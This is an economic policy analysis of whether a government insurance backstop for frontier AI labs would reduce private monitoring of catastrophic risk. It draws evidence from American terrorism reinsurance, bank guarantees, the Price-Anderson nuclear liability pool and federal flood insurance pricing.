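Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011), in *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance*, looked for moral hazard among insurers. Using data on the policies of hundreds of American companies, they compared ordinary property insurance, which the government does not reinsure, with terrorism insurance, which it reinsures for free. Insurers had spread their terrorism risks much less widely than their property risks. Concerns about having enough ready cash also had less influence on how much terrorism cover they sold than on how much property cover they sold.

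An invented example shows why the Act might have this effect. An insurer with the same $1 billion deductible covers $6 billion of buildings, either all in one of six city districts or $1 billion in each. Terrorists destroy one of the six districts, each equally likely to be the target.

| Where the buildings are | Possible loss to the insurer | Average loss without the Act | Average loss with the Act |
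|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in each of six districts | $1 billion for certain | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| All $6 billion in one district | One chance in six of losing everything there | $1 billion | About $330 million |

Without the Act, an insurer's average loss is the same whether it concentrates its buildings or spreads them out, and an insurer that wants to avoid ruin will spread them out. With the Act, an insurer that concentrates its buildings loses only $2 billion one time in six, so its average loss falls by two-thirds. An insurer that spreads them out gets no help, because its loss never exceeds its deductible.

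Michel-Kerjan and Raschky call their findings "tentative evidence" of moral hazard. The caution is reasonable because they compare two kinds of insurance within the United States, although nine OECD countries had terrorism insurance programmes at the time. Terrorism cover may also be harder to spread for reasons unrelated to the Act. If the companies that most want it own towers in a few large cities, insurers' risks will be concentrated even without a subsidy.

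Later data on reinsurance are consistent with the finding. The Treasury reports that private reinsurers have provided more terrorism cover since 2002, but that their cover for natural catastrophes has grown faster. Free federal reinsurance may have displaced some private reinsurance, but terrorism is also harder to predict than hurricanes, which could explain the slower growth.

Michel-Kerjan and Raschky describe moral hazard among insurers, who decide which risks to take on and how closely to watch them. This evidence does not show that the owners of insured buildings became careless.

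### The programme also brought insurers back

Terrorism insurance became widely available again after the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Between 60% and nearly 80% of commercial customers now have it, depending on the measure, according to estimates given by the Congressional Research Service. The broker Aon told the Treasury that the price of terrorism cover for property had fallen by about 80% since the programme began and that the share of customers buying it had risen by roughly 130%. Aon earns money when companies buy insurance, so it has an interest in the programme's survival.

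It is hard to say how much of the recovery the federal money caused, because the Act also required insurers to offer the cover, and fear of another attack on the scale of September 11 may have faded. The best evidence that the money mattered comes from periods when the Act was close to expiring. A coalition of insurance buyers told the Treasury that insurers had issued policies with clauses cancelling terrorism cover if the Act lapsed, which suggests that those insurers would carry the risk only with government backing.

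For terrorism insurance, lower prices may have mattered less than insurers' willingness to sell. *Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2010) studied 1,808 large American corporations and found that price affected their demand for terrorism insurance less than their demand for ordinary property insurance. Companies that need cover to get a loan, for example, will pay more for it if they must. A backstop that charged insurers a fee might therefore lose fewer customers than its supporters fear.

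The deductibles also leave large insurers with a lot at stake. The Treasury modelled a terrorist attack using ransomware that spreads by itself through a widely used operating system. The 61 insurers in the exercise would together lose at least $3.3 billion about once in 100 years and $49.2 billion about once in 1,000 years. Some of the largest might receive no federal money, because their losses would not exceed their deductibles. Those insurers would have as much reason to check their customers' defences against such an attack as without the programme.

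### Did property owners spend less on security?

The Act requires the Treasury to report on six subjects, including the price and availability of cover, but not on policyholders' precautions. Still, the prices suggest that insurance gives most owners little reason to improve their security.

Roughly a third of terrorism cover comes without a separate charge. Where insurers did charge for it within a broader policy in 2025, the charge made up about 2.6% of the premium, so a company paying $100,000 for its policy would pay about $2,600 for terrorism cover. Even if its insurer took 20% off that charge for installing barriers and hiring guards, the company would save only $520 a year.

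The backstop may be one reason the price of American terrorism insurance is so low. In 2006, Michel-Kerjan and Pedell found that the average American company paid less than half what German companies paid for roughly comparable cover under Germany's national programme, and they asked whether the American insurance had become drastically underpriced. But even if the price doubled, the same discount would save the company only about $1,000 a year, far less than a guard's wages.

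Premium discounts could be a much stronger incentive for AI labs than for property owners. If a lab paid $120–200 million a year for the $2 billion policy that Trout proposes, a 20% discount for better safeguards would be worth $24–40 million. Labs would lose that incentive if a backstop led insurers to stop offering such discounts.

Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurance scheme, is a mutual that reinsures its member insurers and can draw on the Treasury if its own funds run out. It charges for cover in advance and has offered discounts on properties that meet recognised security standards. A scheme with a public backstop can therefore still give property owners a financial reason to improve security. The discounts alone don't show how many owners improved their security to get them.

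Even if the American Act did reduce security spending, the public might not be worse off. The economists Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani argued in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (2005) that guarding one building can lead terrorists to attack another. The guards benefit the owner who pays for them but put the neighbours in more danger. Left alone, owners might therefore spend too much on this kind of protection, and subsidised insurance could discourage it.

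That argument applies to only some of what frontier labs do. A lab that protects its model weights well may divert thieves to a competitor, and a lab that delays a risky model may lose customers to a less careful company. But published safety research can protect every lab, and keeping a model from escaping prevents harm to others. Labs are likely to spend too little on this work, so a subsidy that discouraged it would do harm.

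Property owners also differ from labs in what they have to lose. An owner whose building is attacked may lose employees, tenants and years of business, however much the insurer pays. Much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on third parties, and it would affect the lab mainly through liability, lost customers and damage to its reputation. Evidence that property owners stayed careful under a backstop would therefore be only weak evidence that labs would do the same.

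### When banks lose or gain a guarantee

Banks offer a better test of private monitoring because their depositors and lenders can withdraw money or demand higher interest when they see too much risk. Governments have both introduced and removed guarantees for some banks but not for nearby ones, which gives economists a comparison group.

For decades, German local and regional governments guaranteed the debts of public savings banks. After a challenge under European rules on state aid, Germany agreed in 2001 to phase the guarantees out, and debts issued after July 2005 were no longer covered. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Reint Gropp, Christian Gruendl and Andre Guettler, 2014) studies the change by comparing the savings banks with other German banks that had never had the guarantee.

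The savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers, but the other banks did not. Soon after the announcement, investors had also begun to demand higher returns on the savings banks' bonds, while returns on the other banks' bonds stayed about the same. This is what one would expect if the guarantee had been giving investors a reason not to care about risk.

The savings banks also moved away from debt whose price depends most on risk. Because they could choose lenders who would watch them less closely, they may have undone some of the private discipline that the reform restored. A lab that lost a backstop might similarly look for an insurer that asked fewer questions.

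*Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2019) examines eight American states that began insuring deposits between 1907 and 1917, long before the federal government did. The insurance covered state-chartered banks but not the nationally chartered banks that often operated in the same towns, so the economists could compare insured and uninsured banks facing the same local economy.

Farm prices soared during the First World War, giving banks in farming areas many chances to expand. Banks covered by state deposit insurance took more risk and drew deposits away from their uninsured neighbours. Depositors who had once preferred safer banks no longer needed to, because their deposits were insured. When farm prices collapsed after the war, many banks failed and the state insurance funds could not cover the losses.

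The insured banks' growth suggests that a guarantee can make a protected company less careful and also help it take business from more careful competitors. The second effect would not appear in a model of a single lab. If only some labs had public cover, or if insurers with public cover could undercut those without it, customers might move to the companies with the weakest monitoring.

A well-designed AI backstop would probably reduce private monitoring less than the guarantees in both banking studies did. The bank guarantees protected depositors or lenders from losses of any size, whereas a backstop with a high attachment point would leave private insurers to pay for all but the largest accidents. Lenders can also judge a bank partly from its accounts. Investors can learn little from a lab's accounts about the chance that its next model will cause a disaster, so they may overlook that risk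 even without a guarantee.

### Who watches frontier labs now?

Insurers currently do little to monitor the labs' largest risks because they cover so little of them. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at the Lloyd's of London insurance market believed their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

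Insurers that do start monitoring may look mainly at the businesses that use AI. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers test customers' AI systems, hire experts to attack those systems, and work with model providers to monitor customers' safeguards. They also suggest that insurers exclude risks they can't yet bear, such as losses from a failure at a model provider. An insurer that excludes a lab's failures saves nothing by preventing them, so it might help a bank use a chatbot safely without ever examining the company that made it.

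A backstop would give lenders less reason to ask about safety, but many lenders already protect themselves with collateral. A lender that could seize a data centre and rent it to another company would lose much less if the lab failed, with or without a backstop.

Shareholders' influence depends on how much the lab needs their money. Selling existing shares takes no money out of the company, but a lab that regularly needs new capital must persuade investors to provide it. Those investors could insist on safety measures, but they could also press for faster growth, and a backstop that reduced the cost of accidents would strengthen the case for growth.

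A backstop's larger effect could be on whether insurers ever start to monitor labs' catastrophic risks.

### The terrorism programme's terms applied to labs

Suppose one specialist insurer covered five frontier labs for $2 billion each, and each lab paid $160 million a year, the middle of the range that Trout found. Suppose also that Congress backed AI catastrophe insurance on the same terms as terrorism insurance. The insurer would collect $800 million in premiums, and its deductible would be 20% of that, or $160 million. If one lab caused a $2 billion loss, the insurer would pay the deductible plus 20% of the remaining $1.84 billion, for a total of $528 million. The government would pay the rest, almost three-quarters of the loss.

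Suppose a thorough yearly inspection would lower the chance of that loss by half a percentage point. The table shows what the insurer would save on average, not counting the cost of the inspection.

| Cover the insurer sells the lab | Insurer's share of a $2 billion loss | Average yearly saving from the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million, no backstop | $300 million | $1.5 million |
| $2 billion, with the terrorism programme's terms | $528 million | $2.6 million |
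| $2 billion, no backstop | $2 billion | $10 million |

A $5 million inspection would be worthwhile only for the insurer that sold $2 billion of cover without a backstop. A $2 million inspection would also be worthwhile for the insurer with a backstop, but not for the one that sold only $300 million of cover.

Supporters and critics of a backstop compare it with different alternatives. A backstop on these terms would increase monitoring if insurers would otherwise sell labs only a few hundred million dollars of cover. But it would remove most of the insurer's reason to inspect if the law would otherwise make labs buy $2 billion of fully private cover, as Trout proposes.

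Trout lists other tools besides inspection for limiting moral hazard. An insurer can also investigate a claim and refuse to pay if the customer broke the policy's conditions. Under the terrorism programme's terms, the insurer would save only 20 cents for each dollar it refused to pay above its deductible, and it might face a long legal dispute with one of its five customers. So it might pay a careless lab's claim without much argument.

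The insurer would also have less reason to limit how much it could lose from a single defect. Insuring thousands of businesses that rely on the same AI model is like insuring six buildings in one district. Trout and colleagues want insurers and reinsurers to track this exposure across all their policies. Michel-Kerjan and Raschky's findings suggest that free public reinsurance could weaken their motive to do so.

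Much of the problem comes from basing the deductible on premiums. A large general insurer collects billions of dollars in premiums from ordinary customers, so its deductible is high. A new AI insurer with few customers would have a low deductible even if its policies covered very large claims.

Captives would make this worse. The terrorism programme accepts them, and they collected $17.4 billion of the relevant premiums in 2025. Suppose a lab set up a captive, paid it $50 million a year in premiums and caused the same $2 billion loss. The captive's deductible would be only $10 million. It would pay $408 million in total, and the government would pay nearly $1.6 billion, even though no outside insurer had examined the lab.

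A legislature could prevent this by excluding captives and basing the deductible on the amount of cover an insurer sells. If the deductible were half of each policy's limit, the specialist insurer would pay $1.2 billion of the $2 billion loss. The $5 million inspection would then save the insurer $6 million a year, enough to make it worth buying.

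## Did limited liability make nuclear operators less careful?

Limited liability gave American nuclear operators less financial reason to prevent the largest accidents, but nobody has shown that they took less care as a result. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has capped what the industry must pay the public after a reactor accident. Operators could still lose their expensive plants in an accident, and a regulator could shut them down. Both risks probably mattered more to them than damages.

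### From federal indemnity to an industry pool

In the 1950s companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could bring claims far larger than any insurance they could buy. Insurers pooled their money and offered $60 million of liability cover, when no other American industry had been able to get more than $15 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that the 1957 law added a government promise to indemnify an operator for the next $500 million and capped total liability at the combined $560 million.

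In 1975 Congress began to replace federal money with the industry's own. It made the owners of large reactors promise to pay up to $5 million per reactor if an accident at any of them caused more damage than private insurance covered. These retrospective premiums reduced the government's share as the number of reactors grew, until it reached zero when the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982.

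| | 1957 | November 1982 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $160 million | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums from all owners | None | $400 million | $15.8 billion |
| Federal indemnity | $500 million | None | None |
| Limit on liability | $560 million | $560 million | $16.3 billion |

The 2025 amounts come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The pool has 95 reactors, and each would owe a retrospective premium of up to $158 million plus a 5% surcharge, or $165.9 million. Owners would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take between six and seven years. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065. No accident has yet cost more than the private insurance covers, so owners have never paid a retrospective premium.

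Although the table shows private cover growing, it shrank after inflation. Arceneaux and colleagues calculate that the $60 million available in 1957 was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, more than the $450 million that insurers offered in 2019. Nearly all the real growth in total cover came from owners' promises to pay for one another. Supporters of an AI backstop hope that private insurers would gradually take on more of the risk, but the nuclear record offers little evidence that they would.

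Under the Act, operators also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims need to prove only their losses and that the release caused them. The operator's insurance covers anyone else who might be liable, including the companies that designed and supplied the reactor, so a supplier whose faulty valve caused the accident would pay the public nothing from its own funds.

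### Is the government the third layer?

Recent AI proposals often describe the government as the top layer of the nuclear scheme. An essay by aashishreddy refers to a government backstop for damages beyond the collective pool, and Trout and colleagues describe the government as backing both lower layers. This description has been out of date for large commercial reactors since 1982.

Under 42 U.S.C. § 2210, as reproduced by OpenJurist, the NRC must indemnify only licensees from whom it requires less than $560 million of financial protection. It requires far more than that from large reactors. Arceneaux and colleagues list the federal indemnity available to large reactors as $0, and the NRC told Congress that its obligations to them had "effectively been eliminated". The Congressional Research Service also writes that the NRC indemnifies reactor owners against damages above the limit, but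 the law does not support that statement.

If an accident costs more than the pool can pay, the law sets out a political process:

1. A federal court decides that claims may exceed the limit.
2. Within 90 days, the president sends Congress an estimate of the excess damage, possible sources of money and at least one plan for compensating victims in full.
3. Congress reviews the accident and takes whatever action it considers necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation".
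4. Congress may raise the money through a tax on reactor owners, which the Act expressly leaves open.

The Price-Anderson Act vaguely promises disaster relief for damage beyond what the pool covers, but it sets aside no money and names no amount. Owners pay no premium for this relief and have no contract under which the government would pay their debts. Neither the promise nor the cap on owners' liability is therefore a public backstop.

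The government does have two smaller roles inside the pool. It can advance money for victims if the yearly limit on premiums leaves too little cash, then recover it from later premiums with interest. If an owner can't pay its share, the NRC can guarantee the payment and take a claim on the plant. An AI scheme could copy this arrangement, which gets money to victims quickly and leaves most of the loss with the industry.

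The federal government still directly indemnifies university reactors, small power reactors and the contractors who run government nuclear sites, though the contractors can face penalties for safety violations. According to the Congressional Research Service, a plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors could carry a single insurance policy of no more than $74 million. It would owe no retrospective premiums, and the government would pay further damages up to a total of $560 million. Operators of some of the newest designs could therefore have the least private money at stake.

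### What an operator stands to lose

Suppose an accident at a plant with one reactor causes $50 billion of damage to the public. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates from operators' own risk studies, in which the offsite economic cost of the worst accidents ranged from $6 billion to $57 billion.

| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion |
| Owner of the damaged reactor | $0.17 billion |
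| Owners of the other 94 reactors | $15.6 billion |
| Victims, unless Congress acts | $33.7 billion |

The owner of the damaged reactor pays no more than the owner of any other reactor. In the earlier example of four AI labs, the lab that caused the disaster had to pay the first $50 billion before the others contributed. A nuclear operator has no comparable retention for harm to the public.

Without insurance, an operator with $5 billion in assets could lose all of it under ordinary liability. Under the Act, it would owe about 3% of its assets. The cap explains very little of this difference, because a $16.3 billion judgment would take all of the operator's assets, just as a $50 billion one would. Most of the lost incentive comes from the insurance and the equal sharing of damages below the cap.

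Arceneaux and colleagues accept that some moral hazard may exist. An owner has less reason to make a special effort to prevent a very large radioactive release if its liability would be the same for a smaller one. In *How Utilities Evade Nuclear Disaster Responsibility*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader argued that companies are unlikely to be fully careful unless they are fully liable, and cited the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

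However, that accident shows how much an operator can lose apart from damages. Insurers paid about $71 million in public claims and legal costs. Cleaning up the damaged reactor took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times as much. The undamaged reactor next to it stayed shut until 1985. A company that cared only about its own money would have had good reason to prevent the accident even if the public could never sue.

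Property insurance has since reduced some of this exposure. Owners must now carry at least $1.06 billion of cover for stabilising and decontaminating a site, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. This cover doesn't have to pay for a new reactor or years of lost electricity sales.

### Why estimates of the subsidy differ tenfold

Economists have valued the liability cap by estimating what operators would pay to insure the liability it spares them. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put this subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year under the limits Congress set in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million.

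Nobody sells the missing insurance, so it has no market price. Estimates of what it would cost start from the price of the cover that insurers do sell and assume a rate at which accidents become rarer as they become larger.

An invented example shows how much the subsidy depends on that assumption. Suppose an accident costing more than $500 million happens once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the worst possible accident costs $200 billion. Let each reactor's yearly chance of a loss above *L* billion dollars be 0.001 × (0.5/*L*)^*a*, where a higher *a* makes large accidents rarer. The subsidy is the average yearly loss between today's $16.3 billion limit and $200 billion, which equals the area under that curve between those two amounts.

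| Value of *a* | How much rarer accidents become with each tenfold rise in cost | Subsidy per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 3 times | $14 million |
| 1 | 10 times | $1.3 million |
| 1.5 | About 32 times | $0.13 million |

The first two rows differ by about as much as the published estimates do. All three rows assume the same chance of a loss above $500 million, so we could learn little about which is right from the price of the first $500 million of insurance. Anyone pricing a backstop for AI catastrophes would have the same difficulty, with even less experience to draw on.

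Neither published estimate measures how careful operators were. A subsidy that is the same for safe and unsafe reactors mainly encourages companies to build and run more of them. It affects how careful operators are only if full liability would have rewarded the safer ones. A Cato Institute article argues that an economic case for the liability cap must show that it offsets another market failure. For example, coal plants may not pay for the harm their pollution does. That could justify having more reactors, but not running them less safely.

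### What the insurers saw

One pool, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), sells all the nuclear liability insurance in the United States. Trout reports that its specialised engineers regularly inspect plants and share their findings and recommendations with the owners. ANI's member insurers could also lose more on a policy than they once did. In 1998 they kept 31% of a $200 million policy, or about $62 million, and passed the rest to reinsurers. By 2019 they kept 66% of a $450 million policy, or $297 million.

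ANI rates each site on the reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. Arceneaux and colleagues report that size and location usually affect the premium most, and an owner can hardly change either once the plant is running. ANI does adjust the premium based on how a plant's record compares with those of other insured reactors, but the amounts are small. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour would bring in $960,000 a day, so a 20% discount on that premium would equal less than six hours of revenue.

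ANI also puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve, holds it for ten years and then refunds part of it to owners, depending on the whole industry's claims. It had returned about 62% of the reserve premiums that owners paid from 1957 to 2008. These refunds give owners a small shared interest in safety, but they don't reward one plant for being safer than another. The inspections were probably more useful than the pricing.

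The prices did contain information about risk. A 1981 analysis found that insurers were charging as if a serious accident would happen once every 400 reactor-years, while the official estimate was once every 20,000. A rough version of this calculation with current prices shows that an annual premium of $1.1 million would pay for one total loss of a $500 million policy every 455 years. By the same method, the 6–10% of the policy limit that insurers told Trout they might charge a frontier lab each year would imply a total loss every 10 to 17 years.

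These figures overstate how dangerous insurers think their customers are, because premiums also have to cover expenses, profit, smaller claims and a margin for uncertainty. Nuclear insurers have spent almost two and a half times as much on investigating and defending claims as on paying claimants.

Even so, the accident at Three Mile Island fit the insurers' view of the risk much better than the official one, though a single accident can't establish the true rate. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before it. The chance of at least one serious accident in that time would have been about 2.5% at the official rate and about 71% at the rate implied by the premiums. The insurers' caution did not prevent the accident, which happened at a plant they insured.

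### Three Mile Island and the inspectors who followed

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down, with no detectable harm to anyone's health. Private insurers had $140 million of cover available, and other reactor owners had promised retrospective premiums. The government still provided some indemnity because the country had fewer than 80 large reactors. Critics can fairly say that the accident happened under limited liability, but the operator was also federally licensed and had a very expensive reactor to lose.

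Later that year the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which they inspect one another's plants and share good practice. Trout cites commentators who found it very effective. In one case, after a utility ignored warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

INPO's influence also comes from insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that the utilities set up after the accident, insures the plants themselves and uses INPO's findings to set its premiums. NEIL's members must belong to INPO, and only NEIL sells the $1.06 billion of property cover that the NRC requires, so an owner that left INPO would struggle to keep the insurance it needs to operate. By 2019, NEIL had also reinsured about 27% of ANI's liability risk, so the operators had money at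 stake in the first layer of liability cover for one another's accidents as well.

aashishreddy suggests that operators created INPO partly because they might have to pay for one another's negligence. The amounts make it doubtful that this was a main reason. In 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for someone else's accident, and Three Mile Island did not cost enough to require even that. Congress raised the maximum to $63 million only in 1988, almost nine years after operators created INPO.

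Trout attributes the industry's success at regulating itself to peer pressure, the fragile public trust that all operators shared, and the constant threat of government action. Today's maximum retrospective premium of $165.9 million gives owners a stronger financial reason to watch one another, but they were already doing so when the premiums were small. So retrospective premiums alone might not produce an equivalent of INPO for frontier AI.

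### Safety after the utilities sold their reactors

When several US states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold roughly half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. Some people feared that profit-seeking owners would neglect safety. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) tests this by comparing reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales, using records of events such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved, even though the reactors produced more electricity.

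A likely explanation is that safety and profit often go together at a nuclear plant. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing until it restarts. Regulated utilities could often recover their costs from customers, but the new owners depended on selling electricity, so they had more to gain from avoiding faults.

The liability cap applied to both groups of reactors, so Hausman's result doesn't show that the cap was harmless. The result also concerns fairly common events, and an owner might get better at preventing the faults that interrupt production while still neglecting a disaster it never expects to see.

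The industry pool depends on owners being able to pay after a disaster, and the sales also made it less secure. In 2002, the United States Senate heard testimony that restructuring and the financial troubles of companies such as Enron raised questions about whether owners could pay their retrospective premiums. Arceneaux and colleagues later examined the finances of selected owners and concluded that they could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year, but that smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay more.

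### How much can the cap explain?

A good test would compare similar reactors with and without a liability cap. This isn't possible in the United States, because the Act covers every large commercial reactor and Congress changed the terms for all of them at the same time.

Regulation changed as well. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission recommended in *Commission Recommendations* that the regulator set higher standards for licensing operators and accredit the institutions that train them. It also wanted a presumption in favour of safety improvements unless their cost clearly outweighed the benefit. From 1988 the NRC asked owners to look for weaknesses in each plant that could cause a severe accident, and in 2000 it introduced a new system for inspecting plants and measuring their performance. Any improvement in safety over these decades can't be credited to limited liability.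 It also doesn't show that limited liability did no damage, since operators might have done more to improve safety without it.

Japan is a rough comparison, because its law does not limit an operator's liability. The Fukushima accident still happened in 2011, and Arceneaux and colleagues say it caused more than $200 billion of damage. Japanese law had required operators to arrange only about $1.1 billion of cover, and the government had to intervene financially. The accident followed an earthquake and a 45-foot tsunami, so it is weak evidence of how careful American operators would have been without a cap. But it does show that unlimited liability may add little when the company cannot pay.

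The cap alone probably did little to make most American utilities less careful, because few could have paid more than $16.3 billion anyway. The arrangements for covering damage below the cap are more likely to have weakened care, because careless and careful operators pay the same under them. Licensing and inspection may well have made up for that, but nobody has measured by how much.

### What frontier labs have in common with reactor operators

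Frontier labs resemble nuclear operators in some ways that help safety. There are few of them, and an accident at one could turn the public against all. A pool of five labs would give its members a strong reason to inspect one another. To match the $15.8 billion that reactor owners have promised, each lab would have to promise about $3.2 billion, compared with $165.9 million per reactor. But if the lab that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the pool would lose a fifth of the promised money.

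Nuclear operators had reasons to be careful apart from liability, but those reasons are weaker for AI labs. A reactor accident damages the operator's own plant first, whereas an AI model could cause enormous harm without damaging the lab's computers, and the lab might keep selling access to it. Preventing faults also keeps a reactor earning. More reliable models can likewise attract customers, but a lab that delays a model to test for rare dangers loses sales.

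Reactors are also easier for insurers to inspect than frontier AI systems, because a reactor keeps the same design and location for decades. The NRC can stop a reactor from operating, whereas frontier labs have no comparable operating licence to which a government could attach requirements for insurance and peer inspection. The labs' products also change quickly, so an inspection could be out of date before the insurance policy expired. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months.

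A $16.3 billion liability cap, copied from the nuclear industry, would also spare a rich AI lab far more than it spares a typical utility. Most utilities couldn't pay that much anyway, but it is less than 1% of the roughly $1.75 trillion that the Associated Press reported as Anthropic's value after its first day of trading.

Legislators would also have to decide who counts as the operator. If they chose the businesses that use AI models and copied the nuclear rules, those businesses' insurance would cover the labs' liability, just as a nuclear operator's insurance covers the reactor designer's. Trout avoids this by proposing that developers alone be liable for catastrophes. The Act also forbids punitive damages when the government has to pay under an indemnity. Copied for AI, that rule would conflict with Weil's plan to punish labs for near misses. Courts disagree about whether the ban also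 applies when private money would cover the whole award.

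## Can a government charge for risk?

A government can charge for risk, but the US National Flood Insurance Program suggests that it will start late and undercharge. The programme took 53 years to begin pricing houses individually, and at the end of 2022 two-thirds of its policies still cost less than their risk warranted. Flood insurers have decades of claims to learn from, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. One proposal would therefore set the price by surveying experts, and another by selling the risk to investors.

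### Insurance in exchange for building rules

Congress created the flood programme in 1968 because private insurers could not cover floods profitably. Insurers knew too little about the risk to price it accurately, according to *Flood Insurance* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The government insures property owners directly, so the programme is a test of public pricing, not of a reinsurance backstop. Private companies sell most of the policies and keep about 30% of the premium for their work, but bear none of the risk.

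Residents can buy this insurance only if their town or county joins the programme. To join, it must enforce rules on land use and construction in areas with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the programme, sends inspectors to check. Since 1973, owners in these areas have generally needed flood insurance to get a federally backed mortgage, so a town that stays out makes its houses harder to sell.

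Most places accepted the bargain. Horn (2026) told Congress in *Mitigation and Multiple Loss Properties* that 22,745 communities had joined the National Flood Insurance Program by March 2026. FEMA credits the building rules with preventing almost $2.4 billion of flood damage a year, though this is the agency's assessment of its own programme.

FEMA's Community Rating System also takes 5% to 45% off residents' premiums in towns that do more than the minimum, such as preserving open land or improving flood warnings. Residents of participating towns hold more than 72% of all policies, but as of October 2025 only 28 of these towns had earned discounts of 30% or more. Everyone in a town gets the same percentage whatever they do to their own house, so the discount gives town officials more reason to act than it gives owners.

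The discounts also depend on someone running the system. In March 2026, local governments reported that the contract to administer it had been cancelled, and Horn could find no information from FEMA about its status. *Lewes property owners will get a larger discount on flood insurance* (Matheny, 2026) reported in July that FEMA had since raised the Delaware city's rating, so the system had not disappeared entirely.

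### Why premiums fell behind the risk

Under the 1968 law, premiums were meant to be both "risk-based" and "reasonable", and for decades Congress gave more weight to keeping them reasonable. Owners of houses built before FEMA had mapped their area paid a subsidised rate. If a new map put a house in a more dangerous zone, the owner could keep paying the old zone's rate, a practice FEMA called grandfathering.

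Even the undiscounted prices were crude. FEMA based them largely on a house's flood zone and its height above the expected flood, and it used the same rates across the country. It charged as much for $250,000 of cover on a $250,000 house as on a $5 million one. A flood has to destroy the cheaper house to cause a $250,000 claim, but only has to damage 5% of the expensive one. Owners of modest houses therefore tended to pay too much and owners of expensive houses too little. Priest predicted something close to this when he argued that governments charge everybody an average price.

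Houses that have flooded repeatedly and still lack protection make up about 2.5% of policies, according to *Flood Risk Mitigation* (Cackley, 2026). As of December 2021, properties with two or more losses had received 48% of all the money the programme had ever paid in claims. The two groups aren't identical, because some houses that flooded in the past have since been protected or are no longer insured. The number of unprotected houses with repeated losses grew from about 131,000 in 2009 to 227,000 in 2026.

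FEMA now charges more after repeated claims, but it counts only floods since April 2023. In Cackley's example, a house in South Carolina has a $1,507 premium and one recent flood. A second claim would add $482 a year, and a third would bring the surcharge to $964. The government can correct a flood premium this way because the same house can flood twice, but the first claim from an AI catastrophe might be the largest the government ever paid.

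### Pricing each house

In October 2021 FEMA introduced Risk Rating 2.0, a method that prices flood insurance for each house separately. It simulates thousands of possible floods, includes sources of flooding that the old method left out, such as heavy rain, and accounts for the cost of rebuilding the house. Premiums fell immediately for about 19% of policyholders. GAO concluded that the method substantially improved pricing, which is good evidence that a government agency can tell high risks from low ones.

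The law stops FEMA from raising most premiums by more than 18% a year. GAO describes a hypothetical owner who had been paying $1,017 when the full price was $2,200. In the first year FEMA could charge only $1,200, plus $288 in fees.

The limit also weakens the owner's incentive to reduce the risk. Suppose this owner protects the house well enough to lower the full price from $2,200 to $1,500, and that full prices don't otherwise change.

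| Year | Premium without protection | Premium with protection | Share of the $700 risk reduction that the owner saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | $1,200 | 0% |
| 2 | $1,416 | $1,416 | 0% |
| 3 | $1,671 | $1,500 | 24% |
| 4 | $1,972 | $1,500 | 67% |
| 5 | $2,200 | $1,500 | 100% |

For the first two years the owner saves nothing, because the legal limit already holds the premium below both full prices. Cackley likewise says that protecting a house lowers the premium now only for owners who already pay the full price, and that for others it reduces future increases. In the earlier example of a $500 billion AI disaster, the premium had to reflect at least 56% of each change in risk to keep the lab as careful as it was without a backstop. A capped premium can reflect much less than that, even when the agency has measured the risk correctly.

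A perfectly priced premium would not make every precaution worthwhile either. Raising an existing house above flood level cost the federal government an average of $107,000 between 2008 and 2014. Even if this eliminated a yearly premium of $1,288, the owner would need 83 years to recover that sum. Building rules can work better here because they apply before construction, when a higher floor usually costs much less.

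### The size of the underpricing

In December 2022 the median premium was $689, and GAO calculated that it would have to reach $1,288 to reflect the full risk. For 9% of policies, the premium would eventually have to rise by more than 300%. An increase that large would take at least nine years at 18% a year.

GAO estimated that it would take until 2037 for 95% of policies to reach the full price, and that by then the programme would have collected about $27 billion too little. The shortfall for 2023 alone was $2.7 billion, in a programme that collects about $4.6 billion a year. In 2017, the Congressional Budget Office had estimated a yearly shortfall of only $0.7 billion. The two offices used different methods, but the gap between their estimates suggests that Congress knew little about the cost of its discounts before FEMA priced each house.

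The shortfall doesn't appear in the federal budget, so Congress can overlook it for years, until a bad flood forces FEMA to borrow from the Treasury. An underpriced AI backstop could also appear to cost nothing until the first disaster.

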